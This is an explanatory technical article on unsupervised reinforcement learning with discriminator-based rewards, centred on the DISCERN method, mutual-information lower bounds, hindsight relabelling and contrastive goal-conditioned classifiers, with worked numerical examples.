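# Unsupervised reward learning by discriminating among visited states

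## Rewards, goals and learning without labels

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. In most applications a person writes the rule that produces the reward, which is hard work. For four-legged robots, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) write in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* that engineers have to balance task performance, robustness and energy use by tuning many parameters.

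Unsupervised reward learning tries to train an agent without a task reward, which comes from outside and encodes a task somebody wants done. It uses an intrinsic reward instead, which the agent computes from its own experience without labels from a person. One family of methods gets this reward from a discriminator, a learned classifier that predicts which goal, behaviour or source a visited state came from. Suppose the agent is instructed to go to one of several places. If a classifier can identify that place from the agent's final position alone, the agent must have some control over where it ends up. The classifier's success can therefore serve as the reward, without anyone deciding which places are worth going to.

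### A small example

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a five-by-five grid. Its state, meaning its situation at one time step, is the cell it occupies, and its actions are to move up, down, left or right. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, usually written as a probability π(a | s) for each action a in state s. The task reward is 1 for entering the top-right corner, which also ends the episode (one run from start to finish), and 0 for every other move.

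The agent's aim is a large return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come with later ones shrunk. The textbook definition, as in Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies each further step of delay by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a policy that goes straight to the corner collects its reward of 1 on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A policy that wanders and arrives on the eighth move gets a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Both earn the same reward, but the quicker policy has the higher return. The distinction between reward and return matters more when reaching a good outcome requires giving up some reward at first. Bista gives the example of a drone that is low on battery while it hovers over a crowd of users. Staying put earns reward now, but flying off to recharge may earn more in total.

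### Goals and skills

A policy trained on the top-right reward learns only to reach that corner, so sending the agent to the bottom-left corner means training again. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes a goal state g as an extra input, so one policy can cover all 25 cells. In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018), the agent receives a random goal at the start of each episode, drawn for instance from all the states it has visited before. It acts for T steps and receives a reward only at the last step, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well its final state achieves the goal. The motivation is that an agent has mastered its environment if it can get from wherever it is to any reachable state.

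A skill is a policy fixed by a code z, such as a whole number from 1 to 30, and changing the code changes the behaviour. Unlike a goal, which describes a state that the agent either reaches or doesn't, a code has no meaning before training. It gets its meaning only from what the agent learns to do when given that code. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) uses the older term "option" for a policy with a rule for when to stop, and its options also start as codes with no meaning.

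### Why the reward is easy on a grid and hard with a camera

The goal reward is easy to write on the grid, where it is 1 if the agent's state equals the goal state and 0 otherwise. Robots with position sensors need a slightly looser reward. In the standard version, which appears in *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, a function φ picks out the coordinates that the goal concerns, such as the position of a block. The reward is 0 if those coordinates are within a tolerance ε of the goal and −1 otherwise. A person chooses both φ and ε, and so decides in advance which parts of the state matter.

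An agent with a camera observes only an image of its state, and the equality test fails on images because two pictures of the same scene nearly always differ in some pixel. Rewarding small pixel-by-pixel differences from the goal image is also unreliable. If the agent appears as a 4-by-4-pixel white square on a black background and is 4 pixels to the side of its target, 32 pixels differ, 16 at each position. If it is 40 pixels away, 32 pixels still differ. Pixel distance therefore doesn't show whether the agent is getting closer until the square overlaps its target. If a 10-by-10-pixel white fish also drifts about in the background, its movements can change 200 pixels, so the reward depends mostly on the fish, which the agent does not control.

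Warde-Farley and colleagues encountered this problem in two Atari games, Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine among fish, and Montezuma's Revenge. They counted a goal as achieved when the player's character finished within 10% of the playable range, in each direction, of its position in the goal image. Agents with a pixel-distance reward did not learn to reach goals reliably in either game. Agents trained with the paper's method, DISCERN, which uses a discriminator-based reward, reached a large fraction of the goals. In Seaquest, they matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish. The researchers hypothesize that the failed rewards were too closely tied to visual similarity, which fits the arithmetic.

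Pixel distance can be a usable reward in some settings. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), agents had to arrange a simulated rope of pearls into given shapes. A pixel-distance reward gave a median error of 0.54, slightly better than the 0.59 from distances between the codes of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. The paper's own method, which learns what the goal is from a few example images, reduced the error to 0.27. But these were clean images with a fixed background, and pixel distance did badly on real images with unfamiliar objects.

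The autoencoder's poor performance is a warning against assuming that a learned code will solve the problem. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) does report that distances in a learned code gave a well-shaped reward for images. But a network trained to reconstruct pictures has to encode whatever takes up many pixels, including the fish. Its training objective doesn't account for which parts of the picture the agent can affect.

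### What "without labels" rules out, and what it lets in

Unsupervised reward learning excludes hand-written rewards, demonstrations (recordings of someone doing the task) and preferences (a person's judgments of which of two behaviours is better). In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), for example, contractors watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in which better things happened; 5,000 labels took roughly five hours' work. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025), the agent instead trains by proposing its own goals and practising reaching them, with "no demonstrations, no rewards, and no preferences". It receives a demonstration only after training, to show it what to imitate.

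Agents can learn quite elaborate behaviour without demonstrations or rewards. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids to reach goals this way. Agents with 4-layer networks fell over or threw themselves at the target. Those with 16 layers walked to it upright, and those with 256 learned to vault a wall in the way.

People still make many decisions before such an agent starts learning, and some, such as the choice of sensors, matter a great deal. Cui and colleagues trained a simulated quadruped to develop 100 skills that a discriminator could tell apart, and varied only the discriminator's input. They measured state coverage, the share of possible states that the robot's behaviour reaches. Coverage was 42.9% with linear and angular velocity as input. Adding the direction of gravity, which gives the body's tilt, raised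 it to 49.6%. Adding joint angles and joint speeds as well lowered it to 22.2%, because most of the skills now consisted of standing still in poses the discriminator could tell apart. Coverage reached 58.7% with three separate discriminators, each with its own share of the sensors.

The coverage score has its own bias because it counts velocity and tilt but not joint angles, which is where the motionless skills differed. The robot's total reward also included six hand-written penalties on things like torque and collisions.

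Designers often choose which sensor readings to use in order to encourage certain behaviour. According to *Constrained Skill Discovery* (2024), work on walking robots commonly shows the discriminator only the body's horizontal position, which strongly biases the robot towards moving around. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) uses body height as an input to the diversity objective to get a robot to crawl, and lists the need for such manual choices as a limitation of its method.

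The environment also reflects human intentions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games without access to the score, rewarding them only for reaching situations they predicted badly. The better of the two main versions outscored random play in 75% of the games. The researchers suspect this is partly because game designers are good at arranging games so that curious players make progress.

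The end of an episode can reveal the task. Burda and colleagues point out that in the brick-breaking game Breakout, an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive will get a high score without ever seeing the score. They therefore hid the end-of-episode signal from their agents. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* also hid this signal and blacked out the score on the screen. Fixing the episode length at T steps, as DISCERN does, assumes that the agent can roughly achieve every goal in that time and gives it no reason to arrive early.

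### Entropy and mutual information

To turn "the classifier can work out the goal" into a reward, one needs a measure of how much a final state reveals about the goal behind it. Information theory supplies one. The entropy of a goal G is the average uncertainty about it before anyone has looked at the outcome:

H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

If the goal is equally likely to be any of the grid's four corners, each corner contributes ¼ × 2 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. This is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the corner. If the goal is always the same corner, the entropy is 0. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats instead of bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

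The conditional entropy H(G | S) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing the final state S. Mutual information is the difference, the form in which it also appears in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

I(G; S) = H(G) − H(G | S)

An agent that always reaches the corner it was sent to achieves the full 2 bits, while one that ignores its instructions achieves 0, however much it moves. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(S) − H(S | G), which is large when the agent's final states are varied overall but predictable given the goal.

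Gregor and colleagues illustrate the measure with three options, one of which always leads to state 1 while the other two always lead to state 2. They argue that the agent intrinsically has only two options, and the mutual information between option and final state is consistent with this. If the agent picks among the three with equal probability, the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. It peaks at exactly 1 bit, the value for two distinct outcomes, when the agent picks the first option half the time, however it divides the other half between the remaining two.

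### A bound that a classifier can compute

The conditional entropy hides a quantity the agent does not have. Written out,

I(G; S) = H(G) + E[log₂ p(g | s)]

where E is the average over episodes and p(g | s) is the true probability that the goal was g, given that the agent finished in s. Calculating it would take knowledge of how often the policy ends in s under every possible goal, and those frequencies shift whenever the policy changes. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, met the same obstacle in the study of noisy communication channels, and got past it with a variational approximation, which replaces the unknown probability with a learned one, q(g | s). In the present setting q is the discriminator.

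The substitution is safe for a simple reason. Split the unknown term in two:

E[log₂ p(g | s)] = E[log₂ q(g | s)] + E[log₂ (p(g | s) / q(g | s))]

For any single state s, the last term averages to Σ p log₂ (p/q), with the sum running over goals. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the discriminator's, and it is never negative. To see why, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Then Σ p ln (q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p, which is at most 0 because the probabilities p sum to 1 and the probabilities q to no more than 1. Reversing the sign gives Σ p ln (p/q) ≥ 0, and changing to base 2 only rescales it. Dropping a term that cannot be negative leaves

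I(G; S) ≥ H(G) + E[log₂ q(g | s)]

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, a computable quantity that never exceeds the mutual information, however bad the discriminator is. The gap between them equals the average divergence, so the bound is tight only when q matches the true probabilities, a condition that *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also derives. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that one can estimate the average in the bound from the agent's own experience, without calculating the probabilities that govern the environment. The guarantee applies to the true average, so an estimate from a finite sample can still exceed the mutual information by chance.

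In the four-corners example, suppose the discriminator always gives the true goal a probability of 0.7. The bound is then 2 + log₂ 0.7, or about 1.49 bits, so the agent's final states carry at least that much information about its goal. They actually carry all 2 bits. Two goals can't both have probability 0.7 in the same state, so each final state must belong to a single goal. The bound is 0.51 bits too low because the discriminator is less confident than it should be.

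A discriminator that is right only 70% of the time gives a much lower bound. Suppose it always assigns probability 0.7 to one corner and 0.1 to each of the others, and the corner it rates most likely is the true goal in 70% of episodes. The average of log₂ q is then 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.1, about −1.36, and the bound falls to 0.64 bits. Most of that −1.36 comes from the wrong guesses, because log₂ q is strongly negative when the true goal is given a low probability.

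Because H(G) is the average of −log₂ p(g), the whole bound is the average of log₂ q(g | s) − log₂ p(g). Gregor and colleagues use this difference, measured in nats and with an option in place of the goal, as the agent's reward at the end of an episode. On the grid, the reward is 1.49 bits if the discriminator gives the true goal probability 0.7, 0 if it gives 0.25 (the same as a blind guess), and −1.32 bits if it gives 0.1. The discriminator and the policy are both trained to raise the bound. The discriminator trains as an ordinary classifier on pairs of goals and final states, which narrows the gap between the bound and the true mutual information. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to finish in states from which the discriminator can identify the goal.

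### Four questions about a visited state

What the agent learns depends on what the discriminator has to recognise. In DISCERN, the discriminator is given the agent's final state, such as the top-right corner of the grid, and has to pick the agent's goal from a set that also contains decoys, which are other visited states. The agent does well if its final state resembles the goal more than the decoys.

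The discriminator can instead estimate whether the corner follows from a particular action. It receives an earlier state, the action the agent took there, and a candidate later state, and classifies the candidate as coming from the same trajectory (the record of one episode) or a different one. Wang and colleagues trained their humanoids with this kind of classifier. The policy learns to prefer actions that the classifier rates as likely to lead to the goal.

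DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), a 2018 method, instead uses a discriminator to guess which skill the agent was following, represented by a code z, from the states the agent passes through. Its reward is the one derived above with z in place of g.

The last option is to reward the agent when the corner is new to it. This requires only a stock of earlier states for comparison, with no goal, action or code. The more easily the discriminator can separate the present state from that stock, the larger the reward. The reward shrinks as the agent keeps coming back, so a corner that gives a large reward on the first visit gives almost none by the hundredth.

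## Recognising which goal the agent was given: the DISCERN method

Warde-Farley and colleagues at DeepMind designed DISCERN (Discriminative Embedding Reward Networks) to train a policy and its reward at the same time. The discriminator learns to measure how similar two images are so that it can pick the goal from among the decoys. The policy's reward is the similarity between the final image and the goal.

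### Where the goals come from

The agent keeps a buffer of 1,024 past observations and draws each episode's goal from it, with every entry equally likely. At each time step, the current observation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overwriting a random entry, so an observation stays in the buffer for about a million steps on average. As the policy improves, the agent reaches places it could not reach before. Observations from some of these places enter the buffer, so the goals become harder without anyone planning a curriculum.

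Random replacement fills the buffer with whatever the agent sees most often. A second version of DISCERN compares the new observation with a randomly chosen entry and usually keeps whichever is further, in pixel distance, from the rest of the buffer. The researchers found that this greatly widened the range of states in the buffer, especially early in training. This version mildly favours novel goals. It also reintroduces pixel distance, but only to select goals, not to reward the agent for reaching them.

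A finite buffer also allows q(g | s) in the variational lower bound to be an ordinary classifier. If a goal could be any image, q(g | s) would have to be a probability distribution over images, which is very hard to model.

DISCERN then drops the entropy term H(G) from the bound, because it contains neither the policy's parameters nor the discriminator's, and maximises only the average of log q(g | s). This is reasonable for a single update, but over a whole training run the agent's behaviour fills the buffer and so affects the entropy of the goals. The agent gets no reward for widening its choice of goals, whereas Variational Intrinsic Control is designed to keep its options as varied as possible.

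### The embedding and the decoys

An embedding is a short list of numbers that a network computes from an image. DISCERN computes it in two stages. The image first passes through h, the convolutional network that the policy uses to process images. A single layer of 32 units, ξ, then turns the output into 32 numbers and scales them to form a unit vector, so that their squares sum to 1. The embedding of an image s is therefore e(s) = ξ(h(s)).

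The similarity of two images is the dot product of their embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Only the small layer ξ is trained on the discriminator's errors. The network h stays fixed during this part of the training, partly to limit how far the discriminator can adapt.

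Comparing the final state s_T with all 1,024 goals after every episode would be wasteful, so DISCERN draws K decoys, d₁ to d_K, from the same buffer. The discriminator's probability for the true goal g is a softmax, which turns similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

q̂(g | s_T) = exp(β e(s_T)·e(g)) / [exp(β e(s_T)·e(g)) + Σₖ exp(β e(s_T)·e(dₖ))]

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. All the experiments used K = 4 and β = K + 1 = 5. Training raises log q̂, which moves the final state's embedding closer to the goal's and further from the decoys'.

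Picking the goal from five candidates is much easier for the discriminator than picking it from the whole buffer. Identifying one of five equally likely candidates takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, while identifying one of 1,024 different images takes 10 bits. The discriminator can therefore be right nearly every time even though the final state contains only a fraction of the information about the goal.

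### One episode

Suppose the agent's final state has a similarity of 0.8 to its goal and of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 to the four decoys.

| Candidate | Similarity | exp(5 × similarity) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.8 | 54.60 | 0.90 |
| Decoy 1 | 0.2 | 2.72 | 0.04 |
| Decoy 2 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.03 |
| Decoy 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Decoy 4 | −0.1 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The discriminator gives the true goal a probability of about 0.90. The policy's reward at the last step is

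r = max(0, e(s_T)·e(g)) = 0.8

The bound suggests a different reward, log q̂, which here is ln 0.90, or about −0.10. Warde-Farley and colleagues found that the similarity worked better. The similarity always lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't depend on which decoys come up. Suppose the agent does the same thing but the decoys have similarities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The probability of the true goal falls to 0.49 and its logarithm to −0.70, but the similarity reward is still 0.8.

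The drawback is that the policy no longer maximises the bound itself. If every image had the same embedding, the policy would earn a perfect reward of 1 in every episode, while the discriminator would do no better than chance, at 0.2. Training the discriminator prevents this, because the discriminator can only improve by moving the decoys' embeddings away from the final state's.

The policy learns from this reward by Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return from each action, given the current state and the goal. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. In DISCERN, the discriminator and the Q-network are separate learners, but Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues later used one contrastive classifier for both roles in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

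### Hindsight relabelling

An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so its final states are unrelated to its goals and the discriminator has nothing to learn from. DISCERN addresses this with hindsight relabelling, which trains on a past trajectory as if a state it reached had been its goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain the idea in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so a learner can still use the failed attempt.

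The simplest test has a state of n bits, each 0 or 1, and n actions that each flip one bit. The reward is −1 at every step until the bits match a random target. With 40 or more bits, a standard agent will practically never hit the target by accident, so every reward it gets is −1. Q-learning with a neural network solved the task only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but easily solved it for 50 bits with relabelling. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them. It requires a learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

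DISCERN relabels a quarter of its trajectories by replacing the goal with one of the last three frames and setting the final reward to 1. Both the policy and the discriminator train on the relabelled trajectories. Training the discriminator on them encourages similar embeddings for frames that are close together in time.

Warde-Farley and colleagues tested how much this matters on the Atari games Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge by changing the share of relabelled trajectories.

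| Version | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel every trajectory, no learned reward | 12% of goals | 11.4% of goals |
| Learned reward, no relabelling | 11.4% | 8% |

Relabelling alone did about as well as acting at random. A simple explanation is that if every training trajectory ends with a reward of 1, the Q-network gets no examples of failure and has no basis for ranking one action above another. The researchers take the result as a sign of how important the learned reward is, but almost any reward that is sometimes low would fix this problem. The rival rewards described below are better evidence for the learned reward, because they had both relabelling and failures to learn from and still did badly on these games.

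The collapse without relabelling is more informative because that version keeps the discriminator intact. It fits a problem that Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) found in related methods in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A flexible discriminator can easily overfit the near-random behaviour of an early policy, which produces a jagged reward that is hard to learn from.

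They also adapted relabelling to skills, by replacing the code the agent was following with the discriminator's guess from the final state. With 1,000 skills on a simulated humanoid, this raised the discriminator's accuracy from 10% to 76% after 10 million steps. With only 10 skills on a simpler two-legged runner, it lowered accuracy from 96% to 93%. Relabelling seems to help most where the policy has a lot to learn.

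### The experiments

Warde-Farley and colleagues compared DISCERN with three other rewards, using the same policy network and relabelling for all of them. The pixel-distance reward shrinks as the squared difference between the final image and the goal image grows, at a rate the researchers tuned for each environment. The autoencoder reward uses an embedding like DISCERN's, but trains it to reconstruct the features from h instead of to pick out goals. The third reward is the output of a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) discriminator, which learns to distinguish the goal image paired with itself (a real example) from the goal image paired with the agent's final image (a fake). This discriminator trains its own convolutional network from pixels, so the WGAN reward differs from DISCERN's in more than the training objective.

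On the two Atari games, with episodes of 50 steps, the autoencoder and WGAN rewards failed just as the pixel-distance reward did. Results were more mixed on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physics tasks. Across six tasks with five training runs each, DISCERN did better than the rival rewards on several but not all. The agents saw only images and chose among at most 11 actions. For each task, the researchers fixed 100 goals and gave the agent 20 tries at each. A try succeeded if the agent ended close to the goal in every dimension it could control, such as each joint angle. As on Atari, close meant within 10% of the dimension's range. Most of the goals were states reached by acting at random for 25 steps from the start, so this is mainly a test of reaching nearby states.

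Scoring each dimension separately shows which parts of a goal DISCERN learned to match. In cart-pole, a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top. DISCERN learned to put the cart in the right place but not to set the pole's angle. In the finger task, a jointed finger can flick a freely spinning object, and DISCERN matched the finger's pose but ignored the object. None of the rival rewards reliably matched any dimension on these two tasks.

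On the manipulator task, where a robot arm has to handle a ball, no method reached more than a negligible share of the goals, though DISCERN controlled more of the individual dimensions than the others. In DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment, DISCERN learned to roughly match the position of the wall and the horizon in the goal image, but not the place and viewpoint from which the image was taken. This failure is understandable, because many places in an arena have much the same view, and matching the horizon may be enough to tell a goal from four decoys.

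DISCERN has also served as a baseline for later work. *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces GPIM, in which the agent first learns skills, then reuses the skill discriminator to reward a second policy for reaching the states that the skills led to. GPIM finished closer to its goals than DISCERN did on navigation, Atari and simulated robot tasks.

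DISCERN and GPIM were given the same goals in a maze with a wall across the middle, to separate the quality of the reward from the choice of goals. DISCERN's reward guided the agent poorly, and learning was prone to getting stuck. A reward based on likeness to the goal can be high just across a wall from it, where the agent still has a long way to go. These comparisons come from the paper that proposed GPIM and used only three training runs per method. GPIM's derivation also assumes that every episode starts from the same state, whereas DISCERN starts each episode where the last one ended.

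### Why the reward follows what the agent controls

Nobody told DISCERN's discriminator to attend to the submarine in Seaquest and ignore the fish, so the preference must come from training.

In a toy version, the submarine is on the left or the right, and so are the fish. The similarity between two images is w × (1 if the submarines match, −1 if not) plus (1 − w) × (the same for the fish). The policy always steers the submarine to the correct side but doesn't control the fish. If w = ½, the final state's similarity to the goal is 1 when the fish happen to match and 0 when they don't. In the second case, a decoy with the wrong submarine position but the right fish also has a similarity of 0, so the discriminator cannot tell the goal from the decoy. If w = 1, the goal always has a similarity of 1 and any decoy with the submarine on the wrong side has −1. The discriminator therefore improves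 by giving the fish no weight. The policy's reward then depends only on the submarine, which makes steering easier to learn.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with a very simple method. They showed that rewarding an agent for a small squared distance to its goal is equivalent to using a fixed discriminator, a bell curve centred on the agent's state with the same width in every direction. They then made the widths learnable, so that each settles near the size of the agent's typical error in that direction.

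In a test, a point moved in two dimensions, with random wind in one of them. The learned widths were 0.368 for the calm direction and 1.648 for the windy one. The penalty for a miss is its size divided by the width for that direction, so the penalty for missing by one unit is about 2.7 in the calm direction and 0.6 in the windy one. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent with learned widths learned to reach goals along a calm dimension faster than an agent with fixed widths. DISCERN belongs to the same family of methods, but it learns an embedding instead of widths.

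DISCERN's reward follows what the agent already reproduces reliably, which may be much less than what it could learn to control. In the cart-pole task, the agent trained with DISCERN matched the cart every time. An agent can also control the pole by moving the cart under it, but this is difficult, and most of the goal images showed poses that gravity makes unstable. For hanging poses, the agent did better with the cruder autoencoder reward. It matched both cart and pole when the pole hung down, but neither when the pole pointed up.

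The small number of decoys probably contributed. Suppose the discriminator could distinguish ten equally likely cart positions but had no information about the pole, and guessed among candidates with the same cart position. With four decoys, it would still pick the right goal 82% of the time, so the pole's angle could add little. With 50 decoys, it would be right only 20% of the time, so the pole's angle could help much more. Even then, the policy might not have learned the harder skill.

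The discriminator might also reward a mere correlation. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, prove that a feature the agent has no influence over can share more information with its actions than a feature it does affect, if a hidden cause drives both the actions and the irrelevant feature. To avoid this, they randomise the actions and test which features respond. On a difficult arm-reaching task with distracting inputs, agents that used only the features that passed this test scored 929, compared with 925 for agents given the correct features and 12 for agents whose features were chosen by mutual information with actions.

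DISCERN has some protection from this problem because it draws its goals at random. In an ordinary episode, no hidden cause can influence both which goal is drawn and the final state, so the goal can affect the final state only through the agent's actions. If the goal can be inferred from the final state, the agent's actions must be the reason.

Relabelled episodes lack this protection because DISCERN picks their goals after the outcome is known. They also encourage the embedding to encode the fish. If the goal is one of the last three frames, its fish are in almost the same positions as in the final image, so encoding them helps to identify the goal. A quarter of the training data therefore favours encoding anything that changes slowly, whether or not the agent controls it. The Atari results suggest that the other three quarters outweighed this in practice, but the only other relabelling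 rates in those tests were 0 and 100%.

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) builds the separation in from the start. It trains a model on recorded experience, without rewards, and splits the embedding into a controllable and an uncontrollable part. One network learns to infer the agent's action from the change in the controllable part. A second learns to infer it from the uncontrollable part, and training penalises the embedding when the second network succeeds. To reach a goal image, the agent plans a path that reduces its distance from the goal in the controllable part alone.

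With two distracting coloured rectangles in the image, CF-JEPA reached 48% of goals on an arm-reaching task, compared with 7% and 10% for two similar models without the split. On clean images it reached 61%, while one of those models reached 86%. Byrd and colleagues suspect that requiring an embedding to encode the agent's own dynamics lowers performance when there is nothing to filter out.

Filtering out what the agent cannot control can also remove information it needs. In one arm-reaching task, the arm has to touch a target that appears at a random place and that no action can move. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) suggests that several methods do badly on this task because they learn embeddings centred on what actions influence and underrepresent the target's position, which determines the task reward. DISCERN's evaluation could not have revealed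 this weakness, because Warde-Farley and colleagues left the target's position out of the score.

### A cooperative game, and whether the players could use a code

Warde-Farley and colleagues also describe DISCERN as a cooperative game between an imitator (the policy) and a teacher (the discriminator). The imitator receives a goal and has T actions to communicate it. The teacher receives only the final state and the list of candidate goals. Both succeed when the teacher assigns the right goal a high probability. This differs from the WGAN reward, where the discriminator is trained against the agent.

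Maximising mutual information doesn't prevent the imitator and teacher from settling on a private code. On the grid with four corner goals, the imitator could go to the bottom left whenever its goal was the top right, and to the top right whenever its goal was the bottom left. A teacher that had learned the swap would still identify the goal every time. The mutual information would be the full 2 bits, because it depends only on whether outcomes identify goals, not on whether they resemble them.

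Neural networks do develop such codes in games about pictures. In the game from *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), a sender and a receiver both see two photographs. The sender knows which one is the target and transmits a single symbol, and both players score if the receiver picks the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, trained players on this game and examined how they represented the images. The two players' similarity judgements correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.98), but only weakly with those of the image features they had started from (0.33). Players trained on photographs also won 95% of games that used random noise instead of photographs, where chance is 50%, so their symbols did not refer to the objects in the pictures.

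DISCERN gives the policy and the discriminator less freedom, because it applies the same embedding to the final state and to the candidates. Suppose they swap corners A and B, so that the agent finishes in B when the goal is A. If a decoy also shows B, its similarity to the final state is 1, the maximum, so A can get at most half the probability. With four equally likely corners and four decoys, at least one decoy shows B in 68% of episodes. The swap also cannot increase the policy's reward, since a final state identical to the goal always gives the maximum.

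If goals had a separate embedding, the teacher could give goal A the embedding of state B, and the swap would work perfectly. Something similar happens when the goals are codes with no fixed meaning. Choi and colleagues gave an agent scrambled coordinates and let the discriminator learn a linear map from them to the goal space. The discriminator recovered the two true directions of movement, but only up to rotation and reflection, so a code that meant "up" in one training run could mean "left" in another. In DISCERN, rotating the embedding rotates the final state and the goal together, so their similarity doesn't change.

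One remaining loophole is for A and B to share an embedding. The agent then earns a reward of 1 in either corner, whichever of the two was its goal. This is worse for the teacher, since merging the four corners into two pairs cuts the information from 2 bits to 1, but training could still get stuck there. If the agent goes to A and B equally often under either goal, ordinary episodes pull the two embeddings together as often as they push them apart. Relabelled episodes break this tie because their final state and goal nearly coincide, so an episode that ends in B with A as a decoy pushes the two embeddings apart. The agent can then earn more by going to the corner it was given.

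The Atari scores are good evidence that the players did not use a swap there, since the scores measure how well the submarine's true position matches its position in the goal image. The low scores of the version without relabelling are harder to interpret, because the players could have found a code or learned nothing. We would also need the teacher's accuracy to tell which.

The shared embedding does not determine which image features count as a match. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that players can win picture games by computing something like a hash, a short fingerprint of low-level detail, perhaps even of individual pixels. In DISCERN the agent must be able to reproduce the fingerprint through its actions. This excludes many low-level features, but a match could still depend on one the agent can control, such as the height of the horizon.

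Details of the game's design can also change what the players communicate. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), players used 1,068 different messages for 3,000 objects when they shared a viewpoint, but only eight, mostly about colour, when their viewpoints differed. The comparable choices in DISCERN are the number of decoys and the variety of the buffer. If all the decoys in DeepMind Lab had shown the same horizon as the goal, matching the horizon would not have helped the teacher, and the players would have needed some other feature of the scene.

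## Telling an action's future states from random ones

DISCERN rewards an agent for resembling its goal, which can happen even when a wall separates the agent from the goal. Another line of work trains the classifier to distinguish states that followed a particular action from states drawn at random from the agent's experience. The classifier's output measures how much the action raises the chance of reaching a given state, so the agent can use it directly to choose actions.

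### What the best classifier computes

A true example starts from a state s and an action a in a stored trajectory and takes the state k steps later. The delay k is random, with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so nearer states come up more often. With γ = 0.99, the average delay is 100 steps. The probability of drawing a state g in this way is

p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ)(P₁ + γP₂ + γ²P₃ + …)

where Pₖ is the probability that the agent is in g exactly k steps after the action. This is the policy's state distribution from that point on: how often it visits each state, with later steps discounted. Random examples come from the same pool of later states but ignore s and a, so g comes up with its average probability, p(g).

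Suppose true and random examples are equally common, and the classifier gives the combination of s, a and g a probability C of being true. Training maximises the average log-probability of the right answer, to which this combination contributes an amount proportional to

p(g | s, a) log C + p(g) log(1 − C)

The slope of this expression is zero when p(g | s, a)/C = p(g)/(1 − C). At the best C, the odds C/(1 − C) therefore equal p(g | s, a)/p(g). The network outputs the logarithm of the odds, a score f, so its optimum is

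f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

For example, suppose the goal makes up 1% of the later states in the agent's experience. One action raises this to 20%, which is 20 times the average, so its score is ln 20, or 3.0. Another raises it to 5%, so its score is ln 5, or 1.6. The agent should take the first action. An action that makes no difference scores 0, and one that makes the goal less likely than usual scores below 0.

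The average p(g) affects the scores but not which action the agent chooses. If the goal had made up only 0.1% of the agent's experience and the two actions still led to it 20% and 5% of the time, the scores would be 5.3 and 3.9. The gap would still be 1.4, the logarithm of 4, because the first action is four times as likely to lead to the goal. The agent never has to estimate how common the goal is, which would be very hard with images.

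### Why the score is a value

A Q-value is the return an agent can expect if it takes a given action and then follows its policy. Suppose the reward at each step is (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is the goal. The discounted sum of these rewards is (1 − γ)(P₁ + γP₂ + γ²P₃ + …), which equals p(g | s, a). The classifier's score is therefore log Q(s, a, g) − log p(g).

In the five-by-five grid, if the agent reaches the corner on its fourth move and stays there, P₁ to P₃ are 0 and every later P is 1. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.9³, or about 0.73, which matches the same route's return under the hand-written reward.

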